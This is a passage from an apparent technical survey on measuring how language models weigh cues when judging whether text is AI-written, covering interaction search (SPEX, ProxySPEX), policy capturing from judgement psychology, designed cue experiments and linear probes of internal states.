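For 1,000 units, SPEX uses three sets of 256 masks, each in one unflipped and 55 flipped versions, so it needs 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs of the model. For 40 sentences it needs 27,648 runs, while removing one sentence at a time needs 41.

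### What SPEX found

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. In the first, a version of DistilBERT trained on sentiment labelled 160 film reviews as positive or negative. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 100 questions each from the benchmarks HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic on the contents of a paragraph. The units were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP and the film reviews. The table compares SPEX's R² on 10,000 unseen masks with that of the best surrogate that scores each unit separately.

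| Texts | R², SPEX | R², single units | Terms SPEX found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 370 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | 114 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 77 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | 36 |

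Interactions matter in these tasks, most of all in short HotpotQA texts, where single-sentence scores leave more than half of the variation unexplained. The advantage of including interactions is smaller for longer texts. Where listing every pair was still feasible, it sometimes worked as well as SPEX. On HotpotQA texts of 32 to 63 sentences, a surrogate with all pairs reached 0.59, compared with 0.57 for SPEX.

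The method also works on closed models that report token probabilities. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. SHAP also gave both occurrences of "trolley" strongly negative scores, but it couldn't show that they acted together with the other two words.

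### ProxySPEX and nested interactions

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number by also assuming that important interactions are nested. If three cues matter as a group, some of the pairs and single cues within it should matter too.

They tested this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, running SPEX until its surrogate reached an R² above 0.9. They then took the combinations with the largest coefficients and removed one unit at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller combinations also had coefficients among the largest.

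ProxySPEX scores the text under random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees built in series, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree first splits the masks on one influential unit, then splits each branch on units that matter within it, so it builds larger combinations from smaller ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. Butler and colleagues report that it matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the runs. It was only three to five times faster overall, because fitting the trees also takes time.

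The experiments that found a tenfold reduction relative to SPEX used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks for $n$ units. For 40 sentences, that is 426 to 1,703 masks, far fewer than the 27,648 that SPEX needs. For 1,000 words, it is about 20,000 to 80,000, a range that includes SPEX's 43,008. The experiments used inputs of at most 512 units, so the tenfold reduction may not apply to longer ones.

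The method can fail when interactions are not nested. Butler and colleagues constructed a function from ten random groups of five units, with no effects for smaller groups, and the trees approximated it poorly. The spelling mistake from the earlier example illustrates the problem. It has opposite effects in ordinary essays and in essays with uniform paragraphs, so its average effect is zero. The trees can still find the pair if uniform paragraphs have an effect on average, because they can split on paragraphs first and then on the mistake. If both cues have an average effect of zero, splitting first on either one does not improve the fit, and the trees can easily miss the pair.

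Thies and colleagues point out that ProxySPEX returns the trees' interactions, which may differ from the model's. Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates the trees' interaction indices much faster and can then estimate a correction from the trees' remaining errors. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX. The correction is most useful below 30 units, because its error grows quickly with the number of units and the order of the interactions. For an essay of 40 sentences, the correction would probably help with pairs if the user can do many runs, but it could worsen estimates for larger groups.

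### An additive judgement can have many terms

SPEX assumes sparsity, where only a few coefficients are large, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail otherwise. Judgements made from many cues may well break this assumption even when they are simple. An additive judgement over $n$ cues has no interactions, but it has $n$ non-zero coefficients besides the constant.

If $K$ terms have an effect, the chance that a given term is alone in its bin is $(255/256)^{K-1}$. The last column of the table shows how many terms SPEX could recover in total by repeated subtraction, assuming all terms are equally large and the measurements are perfect.

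| Terms with an effect | Alone in its bin, one set of tags | Alone in at least one of three sets | Recovered in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 86% | 99.7% | Nearly all |
| 400 | 21% | 51% | Nearly all |
| 1,000 | 2% | 6% | About 7% |

SPEX should therefore cope with forty equal cues but not with a thousand, because a thousand would put about four terms in each bin on average and the subtraction would soon stop. This limit comes from the search method, since ordinary regression could recover all thousand effects in an additive judgement from 1,001 suitable masks.

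Sparsity also depends on the type of term used. If any one of ten cues is enough for the verdict, the Fourier expansion has a constant of about 0.999 and 1,023 other coefficients of about 0.001 each, and SPEX would probably find none of the small ones. It would do no better if all ten cues were needed, because all 1,024 coefficients would then be about 0.001. Some researchers instead use AND terms, which apply when all of a group's units are present, and OR terms, which apply when at least one is. Either rule can then be written as a single term.

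### The evidence that models are sparse

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for AND and OR terms in 50 open language models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. The largest 3% to 5% of the terms were enough to predict the score closely for every possible mask. A question with 13 words to mask has 16,384 possible terms, so even 3% is about 490 terms. An additive judgement of the same words would need only 13 terms.

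Earlier work also proved, as Qin and colleagues explain, that a well-trained network has few large interactions under three conditions. One condition, according to *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), is that interactions of extremely high order have little or no effect. But "few" here means far fewer than $2^n$, so the proof limits the number of terms less than it limits their complexity. A judgement with a separate effect for each of 1,000 words easily meets that standard, although it has too many terms for 256 bins.

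The same problem affects the share of all possible coefficients that SPEX found, which Kang and colleagues report. This share is below $10^{-300}$ for the longest reviews. It would be about $10^{-298}$ for an additive judgement based on 1,000 words, so a tiny share doesn't show that a judgement depends on few cues.

The results for long reviews are better evidence. SPEX's 82 terms predicted the score better than a surrogate with a coefficient for every word, which suggests that a few strong words and combinations account for much of the variation in the score. But the 82 terms left 29% of the variation unexplained. As the reviews got longer, SPEX found fewer terms and its R² fell, as one would expect if it were missing a growing number of small effects. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were as faithful as the full set on reviews and captioned images. However, the full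 set came from the fitted trees, which could have missed small effects too.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) tracked interactions while language models were being fine-tuned on new tasks. Early in training, the models lost many high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects cancelled out. The paper treats these as noise, partly because almost none of them appeared in other models. That interpretation is reasonable, but cancellation alone would not justify it, because real evidence can also cancel out. For example, an essay may contain both typing errors that suggest a human author and stock phrases that suggest AI.

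Even a large interaction may be specific to one prompt. Qin and colleagues changed only details of the prompt's format, such as capital letters and separators. In their published examples where the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions still changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Interactions among many words were the least stable. Interactions were more stable in larger models, and a single worked example in the prompt also made them considerably more stable. Researchers who report that two cues interact in an authorship verdict should therefore check that the interaction persists when the question is reworded.

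### Do these tasks resemble an authorship verdict?

HotpotQA is a poor guide to judgements made from many cues because each of its questions can be answered from at most three sentences, which makes a sparse result almost certain. DROP questions also tend to depend on a few names and numbers. Sentiment classification is closer to a judgement made from many cues, since a long review contains many evaluative words, but one word such as "terrible" can be strong evidence by itself. The sentiment model was also a small classifier trained only for that task, whereas a frontier model may have learned thousands of patterns in AI prose.

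Some cues to authorship are likely to produce many interaction terms. The formula for the variance of sentence length, for example, includes the square of the average length, which contains a product for every pair of sentences. An essay of 40 sentences has 780 such pairs, and possibly none of them stands out.

A frontier model might instead base most of its verdicts on a few stock phrases, in which case SPEX or ProxySPEX would work well. None of these studies examined an authorship verdict, so we don't yet know whether this is the case.

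### How to recognise a dense judgement

A judgement is dense if its effect is spread over many terms. To test for this, a user can fit surrogates of increasing size and measure each one's R² on unseen masks. If the masks keep each unit with probability one half and the coefficients are accurate, R² equals the surrogate's share of the sum of all squared coefficients, excluding the constant. The table applies this to four invented judgements.

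| Judgement | Best 5 terms | Best 40 terms | Best 200 terms | All single units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 strong cues and 35 weak ones | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 equal cues | 0.125 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 equal cues | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 40 cues, equal terms for all pairs only | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0 |

As the surrogate grows, R² rises steeply and levels off near 1 if the judgement is sparse, but keeps rising slowly if it is dense. In the dense case, the last column shows whether the many terms are separate effects, which ordinary regression can estimate, or interactions.

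A low R² can also mean that the user had too few masks to estimate the coefficients well. Adding masks while keeping the surrogate the same size should distinguish the two explanations, because R² will rise only if estimation was the problem. With SPEX, the user can also increase the number of bins from 256 to 1,024, which would take 172,032 runs for 1,000 units. If the larger search finds many more terms and R² rises, the first search was too small.

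Using sentences as units takes less computation and avoids relying on sparsity. An essay of 40 sentences has 821 coefficients up to order 2, including the constant, and ordinary regression can estimate all of them from a few thousand masks, whether or not most are zero. For inputs of moderate length, Kang and colleagues similarly suggest listing the low-order terms and fitting them directly, though with a lasso penalty that could remove weak ones. With words as units, an essay of 750 words would have 281,626 coefficients up to order 2.

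## Measuring cue use by varying the cues

Interaction search deletes pieces of a single text, so its results apply only to that text and to the cues that deletion can remove. Finding out how a model generally uses a cue such as uniform sentence length requires many texts in which that cue varies. From the 1950s onwards, psychologists developed methods for this to study doctors and other experts, because they couldn't inspect the experts' reasoning and didn't fully trust their accounts of it.

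### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pointed out that people usually can't observe what they are judging. A doctor, for example, sees test results and not the disease. In Brunswik's lens model, cues such as these stand between the truth and the judgement like a lens. Each cue has one relationship with the truth and another with the judgement, and a person judges well when the two relationships match. Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond applied this model to clinical judgement, which led to a method called policy capturing (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*).

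In policy capturing, a judge assesses many cases whose cues the researcher has already measured. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of the cues to the judgements:

$$\hat{J} = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of cue $i$, and the fitted weights $b_i$ are called the judge's "policy". The formula has the same form as LIME's surrogate, but LIME's coefficients describe a model's behaviour on altered versions of one text, while these weights describe the judge's behaviour across all the cases.

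Hammond also introduced the lens model equation, which breaks a judge's accuracy into parts. In a form that the statistician Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, it is

$$r_a = R_s R_e G + C\sqrt{(1-R_s^2)(1-R_e^2)}$$

The last column of the table gives averages for 29 clinical psychologists in Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). They used scores from a personality test to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic.

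| Term | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| $r_a$ | Accuracy: correlation between the judgements and the truth | 0.28 |
| $R_e$ | Correlation between the truth and the weighted sum that best predicts it | 0.46 |
| $R_s$ | Correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best predicts them | 0.77 |
| $G$ | Correlation between these two weighted sums | 0.68 |
| $C$ | Correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained | 0.08 |

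The first part of the equation is 0.24 and the second is 0.05, so most of the psychologists' accuracy came from weighting the cues roughly as the best formula would. The rest came from something a weighted sum can't express, such as a useful interaction between cues.

For a human judge, $R_s$ falls below 1 partly because people are inconsistent. A language model whose log-odds can be read gives practically the same score each time it is given the same text. If a weighted sum predicts that score poorly, the model must be using cues the researcher didn't measure, or combining the measured ones in some other way.

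### How well a weighted sum predicts an expert

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, had two people judge the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information. A weighted sum of the nine correlated 0.95 with one judge's ratings and 0.83 with the other's. Both judges repeated the task some days later, which allowed Hoffman to correct for their inconsistency. After the correction, the sum explained practically all the variance in the first judge's ratings but left about 18% of the variance in the second's unexplained.

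Goldberg also replaced each psychologist with that psychologist's own weighted sum. If the judge's formula makes the predictions, $R_s$ becomes 1 and the second part of the equation disappears, so accuracy is $G R_e$. For the average psychologist this is 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the psychologist's own judgements. The formula was more accurate than the person it imitated for 86% of the psychologists. Even when Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. The formula applies the judge's policy without lapses of attention, and this helped accuracy more than leaving out the judge's nonlinear use of the cues hurt it. Averaging the judgements of all 29 psychologists also removed much of the inconsistency, and this average was slightly more accurate than its own formula (0.35 against 0.33).

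The weights may not need to be accurate. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, predicted professors' later ratings of 111 graduate students from three equally weighted cues: the students' test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their previous college. These predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. The admissions committee's assessments had a correlation of only 0.19, though that figure covers 23 of the students. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing cues but bad at combining them.

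### A good fit can hide a different process

If equal weights can predict so well, a formula's accurate predictions are poor evidence that the judge uses its particular weights. They are also poor evidence that the judge adds up cues at all. Suppose a judge answers "AI" only when two cues are both present, and each cue is independently present in half of the texts. This rule is purely configural, yet the best weighted sum of the two cues has a correlation of 0.82 with the verdicts.

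Goldberg recounts an experiment in which this happened with a person. Yntema and Torgerson taught their subjects a configural rule about the size, shape and colour of objects. One subject's answers eventually correlated 0.84 with the correct ones. A linear model of those answers correlated 0.89 with the correct ones, even though the true rule was not linear.

Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. Similarly, a model can reproduce a judge's answers without matching the process that led to them. Hoffman's example was a psychologist who claimed to rate people's sociability from patterns in eight personality scores. He said some scores mattered only in pairs, when both were very high or very low. Hoffman built a model from this description, and it correlated 0.88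 with the psychologist's ratings. A weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.91. This suggests that the psychologist's method was simpler than he believed, but it doesn't prove that he was adding up scores.

Researchers may also have failed to find a better nonlinear model because they tried the wrong ones. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed the data Goldberg had used and added a measure of scatter, which is how much the scores within one patient's profile differ from each other. Models with scatter fitted the judgements better than the linear model did. Uniform sentence length is a similar cue, because it depends on how much the sentences within one text differ in length.

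Researchers also asked judges for their weights, usually by having them divide 100 points among the cues. One of Hoffman's two judges of intelligence gave weights close to the fitted ones. The other's weights were further off, though the linear model predicted that judge's ratings almost perfectly. By 1971, when Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the field in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing*, there were several hundred studies of how people use information in judgements. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite that review for the conclusion that people have real but partial insight into their own weights. They add that stated and fitted weights may differ because the judge lacks insight or is inconsistent, or because the researcher measured something other than what the judge meant by the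 cue's name.

### Varying every cue at once

Policy capturing on natural cases gives weights that are hard to interpret when the cues are correlated, a problem Hoffman discussed at length. In one of his examples, cue 1 correlates 0.4 with the judgements, cue 2 doesn't correlate with them at all, and the two cues correlate 0.71 with each other. Regression gives cue 2 a weight of −0.57. Hoffman proposed multiplying each weight by the cue's own correlation with the judgements, which reduces cue 2 to zero. But a judge might be subtracting cue 2 to correct cue 1, as the imaginary detector in an earlier section subtracted formality from its comma count. Hoffman's method would then give zero weight to a cue that the judge uses.

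Researchers can avoid this difficulty by constructing the cases themselves and varying the cues independently. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) did this with two stockbrokers. One of them chose 11 factors that he considered the minimum needed to recommend a stock, such as the dividend yield and the trend in profit margins. Each factor had two possible values, like "high" and "low", which gives 2,048 combinations. Slovic had the brokers rate only 128 imaginary companies, chosen so that he could still estimate the effect of every factor and every pair of factors if interactions among larger groups were negligible.

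The first broker had picked all 11 factors himself, but only six had a significant effect on his ratings. The factors' separate effects accounted for 72% of the variance in his ratings and their interactions for 7%. For the second broker the figures were 80% and 5%. One of the interactions is an example of configural judgement. The first broker preferred a high dividend when profit margins were falling, because it compensated for poor prospects. When margins were rising, he preferred a low dividend, which suggested that the company was investing in growth.

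Slovic warned that percentages of variance make interactions look less important than they are, because variance depends on the square of each effect. When he summed the sizes of the effects instead, interactions made up 27% of the total for the first broker and 19% for the second. Likewise, a cue with a tenth of another's effect contributes only a hundredth as much variance, so a list ranked by variance will understate the combined importance of many weak cues.

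Varying the cues together also takes far fewer answers than removing them one at a time. Suppose the essay has forty equal cues and the user can see only the model's sampled "AI" or "human" answers. As calculated earlier, detecting the removal of one cue at two standard errors takes more than 7,000 answers per version. Removing each cue in turn requires 41 versions, including the original, so the total is about 300,000 answers.

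Now suppose that every answer comes from a different version, in which each cue is present with probability one half. To estimate a cue's influence, the user compares all the answers with that cue to all the answers without it. About 3,000 answers are enough for all forty cues. Part of the reduction in answers, roughly a factor of five, comes from working with texts for which the model's probability is near one half, where each cue moves it by about 3.5 percentage points instead of 0.7. The rest, a factor of almost 20, comes from using every answer to estimate the influence of all forty cues.

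| Design | Answers needed | Cues in a typical version |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one cue at a time | 300,000 | 39 |
| Keep each cue with probability 0.9 | 25,000 | 36 |
| Keep each cue with probability 0.5 | 3,000 | 20 |

A cue whose true effect is exactly two standard errors would fall short of that threshold in about half of all experiments. If none of the forty cues had any effect, about two would probably pass it by chance. With four times as many answers, researchers would detect nearly all cues with an effect of that size.

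If the model answers without written reasoning and its log-probabilities are readable, far fewer runs are needed, and removing the cues one at a time takes only 41. The main reason to vary them together is then to see how they combine, rather than to save runs.

Removing a cue from the original essay shows what it contributes there, while the random design measures its average influence in altered texts that contain about half of the original cues. For an additive judgement, the two log-odds effects are the same. They differ if, for example, any one of four cues is enough for the full effect. Removing one from the original then changes nothing. In the random design, a cue matters only when the other three are absent, which happens an eighth of the time, so its average influence is an eighth of the full effect. A student accused of using AI probably wants to know about the original essay,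 while someone auditing a detector may care more about the average. Keeping each cue with probability 0.9 is a compromise that keeps the texts closer to the original but takes about eight times as many answers as keeping half.

### Recognising a cue and using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, used designed experiments to measure how 13 language models weigh conflicting reports. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which, for example, two sources disagree about where an object is. In one set of tests they varied three cues in all eight combinations:

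- Source history: trusted checks had confirmed either seven or four of the source's last eight reports.
- Evidence quality: the record identified the object in question either completely or only in part.
- Independence: the reports came either from separate original records or from the same one.

With eight combinations, each cue's effect is a comparison of four cases with four others, so every answer contributes to all three estimates.

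In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues swapped the histories of the two sources, left everything else unchanged, and measured how far the model's choices moved towards the source that now had the better record. In other requests, they asked the model which source had been right more often. The table shows results for six models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Effects are in percentage points, and independence was measured in the eight-combination test.

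| Model | Recognises the better source | Swapping histories | Independence | Order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source about 99% of the time or better, but the influence of that knowledge on their choices ranged from 0 to 100 points. Testing only whether a model can detect a cue therefore can't show that the cue affects its judgement. Qwen3.5-27B almost ignored the sources' records and was strongly influenced by the order of the reports, which was irrelevant. The negative number means it favoured whichever report came last.

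A weak cue can influence a model and still have a measured effect of zero in this benchmark. The open models, including the Qwen models, always gave their most probable answer, so the benchmark would miss a cue that shifted the log-odds without changing the answer. Measuring the log-odds would show whether source history had no influence on Qwen3.8-27B or too little to change its answers.

In the benchmark, a cue's average influence also depended heavily on the texts used to measure it. Independence had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol in the eight-combination test, but its effect was 42.3 points in another test, where two messengers delivered reports from either one shared record or two separate ones. Interactions among the three cues mattered less. A small pilot study found a large interaction between quality and independence, but it didn't recur in the full test of the Qwen models, where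 adding interactions hardly improved the predictions.

The wording of the prompt can also change a cue's influence. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping histories on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the same facts by source made no further difference, but adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. Even adding irrelevant material reduced the influence of text order from 41.8 to 16.0 points. The measured weights therefore describe how a model uses cues with a particular prompt.

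### Comparing a model's weights with an institution's

Researchers can also use Hammond's approach to compare two judges. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) compared language models with the European Court of Human Rights. They took 1,000 decisions on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation, and had GPT-5.4-mini code each case on 45 yes-or-no cues, such as whether there was a long delay. Ten models then decided the cases from structured profiles. Weller and Barkett fitted one set of weights to the court's decisions and one to each model's, then calculated the cosine similarity between the court's weights and each model's. A value of 1 means that the relative weights are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite.

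The similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models with higher similarity were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.85. Including the court's weights in the prompt raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity by 0.91. GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the cues, which may have raised its similarity a little, but two other models scored almost as high.

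In the second comparison, with a historical set of German consumer credit decisions, the similarity of the five models tested ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. They agreed with the bank on only 44% to 54% of a balanced set of cases, about as often as expected by chance. Despite their similar accuracy, the models had very different policies, with DeepSeek-v3.2 approving 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approving 68%. Adding the bank's weights to the prompt helped only slightly. The models relied more on legitimate cues such as the length of the loan, but four of the five gave less weight than before to whether the applicant was a foreign worker, which the bank had taken into account. Weller and Barkett could not tell whether the models were rejecting a discriminatory policy or were unable to adopt an arbitrary one.

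The models' credit decisions were much easier to predict from the cues than the bank's. A weighted sum ranked a randomly chosen approval above a randomly chosen refusal at least 91% of the time for every model, and 78% of the time for the bank. This resembles the old findings about human experts. One likely reason for the difference between the models and the bank is that the models saw only the listed cues, whereas the bank's staff had met the applicants or at least had other documents. The models' own statements about their weights were less informative than the fitted weights and sometimes contradicted them.

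### Correlated cues, odd texts and cues nobody named

An essay is harder to study than a credit application, because its cues don't come in separate fields and are often correlated. If two cues have a correlation of 0.9 in a collection of natural essays, separating their effects takes about five times as many essays as it would if they were independent. A designed experiment needs fewer essays because it varies the cues independently, but it tests the model on combinations that may rarely occur. Brunswik and Hammond objected to such designs for human judges and argued for "representative design", which presents cues in the combinations that people meet in real life.

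Unusual combinations of cues can also change the judgement. Before constructing his companies, Slovic asked the first broker whether any combination of factors would make a company seem unreal, and the broker said no. An essay with forty independently varied cues could easily seem unreal. It might have typing errors in polished sentences, or a chatty opening and a bureaucratic conclusion, and the model might treat the mixture as a sign that somebody had edited AI text. The experiment would then measure the model's response to edited essays. Researchers can check for this by fitting the weights on edited essays and using them to predict the model's log-odds for untouched ones. Good predictions would suggest that the results also apply to untouched essays, but poor predictions could have several causes.

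The hardest limitation to overcome is that the researcher has to name the cues in advance, and even a reasonable list can omit a lot. Chen and colleagues studied 1,396 people who first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity, then rated 29,347 chatbot responses. Features that the survey never mentioned, including length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the response ratings as the researchers' text measures of those qualities.

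With natural texts, a cue missing from the fitted formula makes its predictions of the judgements less accurate. A designed experiment may not reveal the missing cue at all. If all the versions of an essay share the same rhythm, rhythm can't explain any difference between them, and the formula may fit perfectly even if rhythm contributes more to the verdict than all the cues in the formula together. It therefore makes sense to start with natural texts, look for essays whose log-odds the formula predicts badly, and search those for new cues to vary. The same regression also works with properties that a probe reads from the model's internal states, so the cues don't have to be visible features of the text.

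## Probing the model's internal states for the judgement

Most of the methods so far only query the model. If its weights are public, researchers can also record the numbers it calculates while it processes an essay and look for the judgement there.

### The residual stream

A language model processes a prompt in layers, usually several dozen of them. At every token position it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds its own output to that list:

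$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + u_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the list at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $u_t^{(\ell)}$ is what the layer adds. In Llama-3-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Through attention, a layer can bring in information from earlier positions but not later ones. The model predicts the next token from the list at the last position after the final layer. If a prompt contains an essay followed by the question "AI or human?", information about the essay can affect the verdict only by reaching that last position, either directly or through the words of the question.

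### How to train and test a linear probe

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in one such list, which logistic regression turns into a probability:

$$p(\text{AI}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers run the model on texts whose authorship they know and save the list at a chosen layer and position for each text. They fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to these lists, leaving the model unchanged, and test the probe on texts they held back. In a simpler version, the weights are the average list for AI texts minus the average list for human texts. Both versions define a direction in the space of possible lists, and a text's score is its position along that direction.

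Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers used it to test whether a network's layers held information such as parts of speech or sentence length. A probe can therefore test for cues that have no location in the text.

Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B's internal states to detect AI prose. On unfamiliar kinds of text, the probes beat existing detectors by up to 11 points of AUROC, the share of AI–human pairs ranked correctly. They performed strongly with between 10 and 100 training examples. Probes trained on different datasets had similar directions, and nonlinear probes did worse. Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, are less optimistic about raw internal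 states. They say human and AI texts often overlap substantially in these states, so their detector first adds a learned vector to separate them.

### Reading the sum of weak cues

Sensitivity, written d′, is the average score of the AI texts minus that of the human texts, divided by the spread of scores within each group. A d′ of 0 means the scores separate the two groups no better than chance. At a d′ of 1, the AI text scores higher in 76% of pairs made up of one AI text and one human text. A negative d′ means the human text usually scores higher.

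Suppose forty independent cues each separate AI from human texts with a d′ of 0.3, so that any one of them correctly orders 58% of pairs of one AI and one human text. Their sum has a d′ of $0.3 \times \sqrt{40} = 1.9$ and correctly orders 91% of pairs. If the model has added up the cues, a probe can read the total directly, so nobody has to name the cues, delete them one by one or search for their combinations. This also works for cues such as uniform sentence length or the absence of typing errors, provided the model's internal states reflect them.

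The probe's total score doesn't show which cues went into it, and two essays can get the same score from entirely different cues. To find the cues, a user can apply the earlier methods to the probe's score in place of the model score. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead traces which of the model's internal features contribute to a probe's direction.

An accurate probe doesn't prove that the model combined the cues either. If the residual stream holds forty cues separately, a logistic regression probe will combine them. Comparing layers can help settle this. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether conclusions followed from premises. Probes on the earliest layers had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60, and from layer 16 onwards they reached about 0.95. A baseline that measured only word overlap reached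 0.76. The model evidently worked out something about validity in the layers between.

### Represented and used

The model may also represent a judgement without using it in its answer. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 of these questions, half of which had invalid conclusions, while the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.96. However, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" also tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89, although they were always above zero. Moving the threshold for answering "yes", with a correction fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

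Most of the supposedly hidden knowledge was therefore already in the model's output. A fair test compares the probe with the log-odds as well as with the final answers. When the answers are uninformative, this comparison can distinguish several problems. Villuri and colleagues describe three of the problems in the table, and the below-chance case comes from work on authorship.

| Probe | Log-odds of the answer | Likely problem |
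|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The threshold is in the wrong place |
| Accurate | Near chance | The answer does not use what the probe reads |
| Accurate | Below chance | The answer uses cues in the wrong direction |
| Near chance | Near chance | The probe finds nothing for the answer to use |

### Small models that misjudge authorship

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that small models' log-odds were below chance when they judged whether texts were AI-written. The study adds a second lens to Brunswik's lens model. The first lens is encoding, in which the language model turns the cues in a text into internal states, and the second is readout, in which it turns those states into an answer. Probes test the encoding, while the answers depend on both lenses.

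Laubrock studied six families of open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each family had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version that its developer had turned into an assistant. The models judged three sets of German texts:

- 300 chat messages, cut to 25 words. Students wrote 61 of them, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rest under instructions to sound like a private group chat.
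- 103 segments of newspaper articles, 38 by a local journalist and 65 by GPT-5.4.
- 238 summaries of textbook chapters, half by people and half by ChatGPT.

The model score was the log-odds of "KI" (AI) against "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the options. The table gives d′ for these answers, for probes two thirds of the way through the layers, and for a simple classifier that uses only word frequencies. With so few texts, d′ cannot exceed 3.14 for the newspaper segments or 3.73 for the summaries.

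| Texts | Word frequencies | Probes (median) | Base models' answers (mean) | Post-trained models' answers (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1.73 | 1.35 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Newspaper | Near maximum | 2.66 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Textbook | Near maximum | 3.70 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' answers barely distinguished them. In 23 of 36 cases, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. A badly placed threshold could explain that, but not why several models gave human texts higher log-odds of "AI" than AI texts. When queried in its chat format after post-training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.30 on the newspaper segments, which means it gave the AI text the higher log-odds in only 18% of human-AI pairs.

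Here, "represented" means only that the cues were available inside the models. The probe results don't show that the models had combined these cues into a judgement. Word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, and on the chats, a probe on the average input embedding, before any layer had processed the text, reached 1.48.

The cues also differed between corpora. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on newspaper segments separated the chats with the wrong sign (d′ of about −0.5). This seems to conflict with the shared direction that Quaremba and colleagues found, possibly because their training sets mixed several kinds of text or several AI generators, whereas Laubrock's newspaper probe learned from a single genre.

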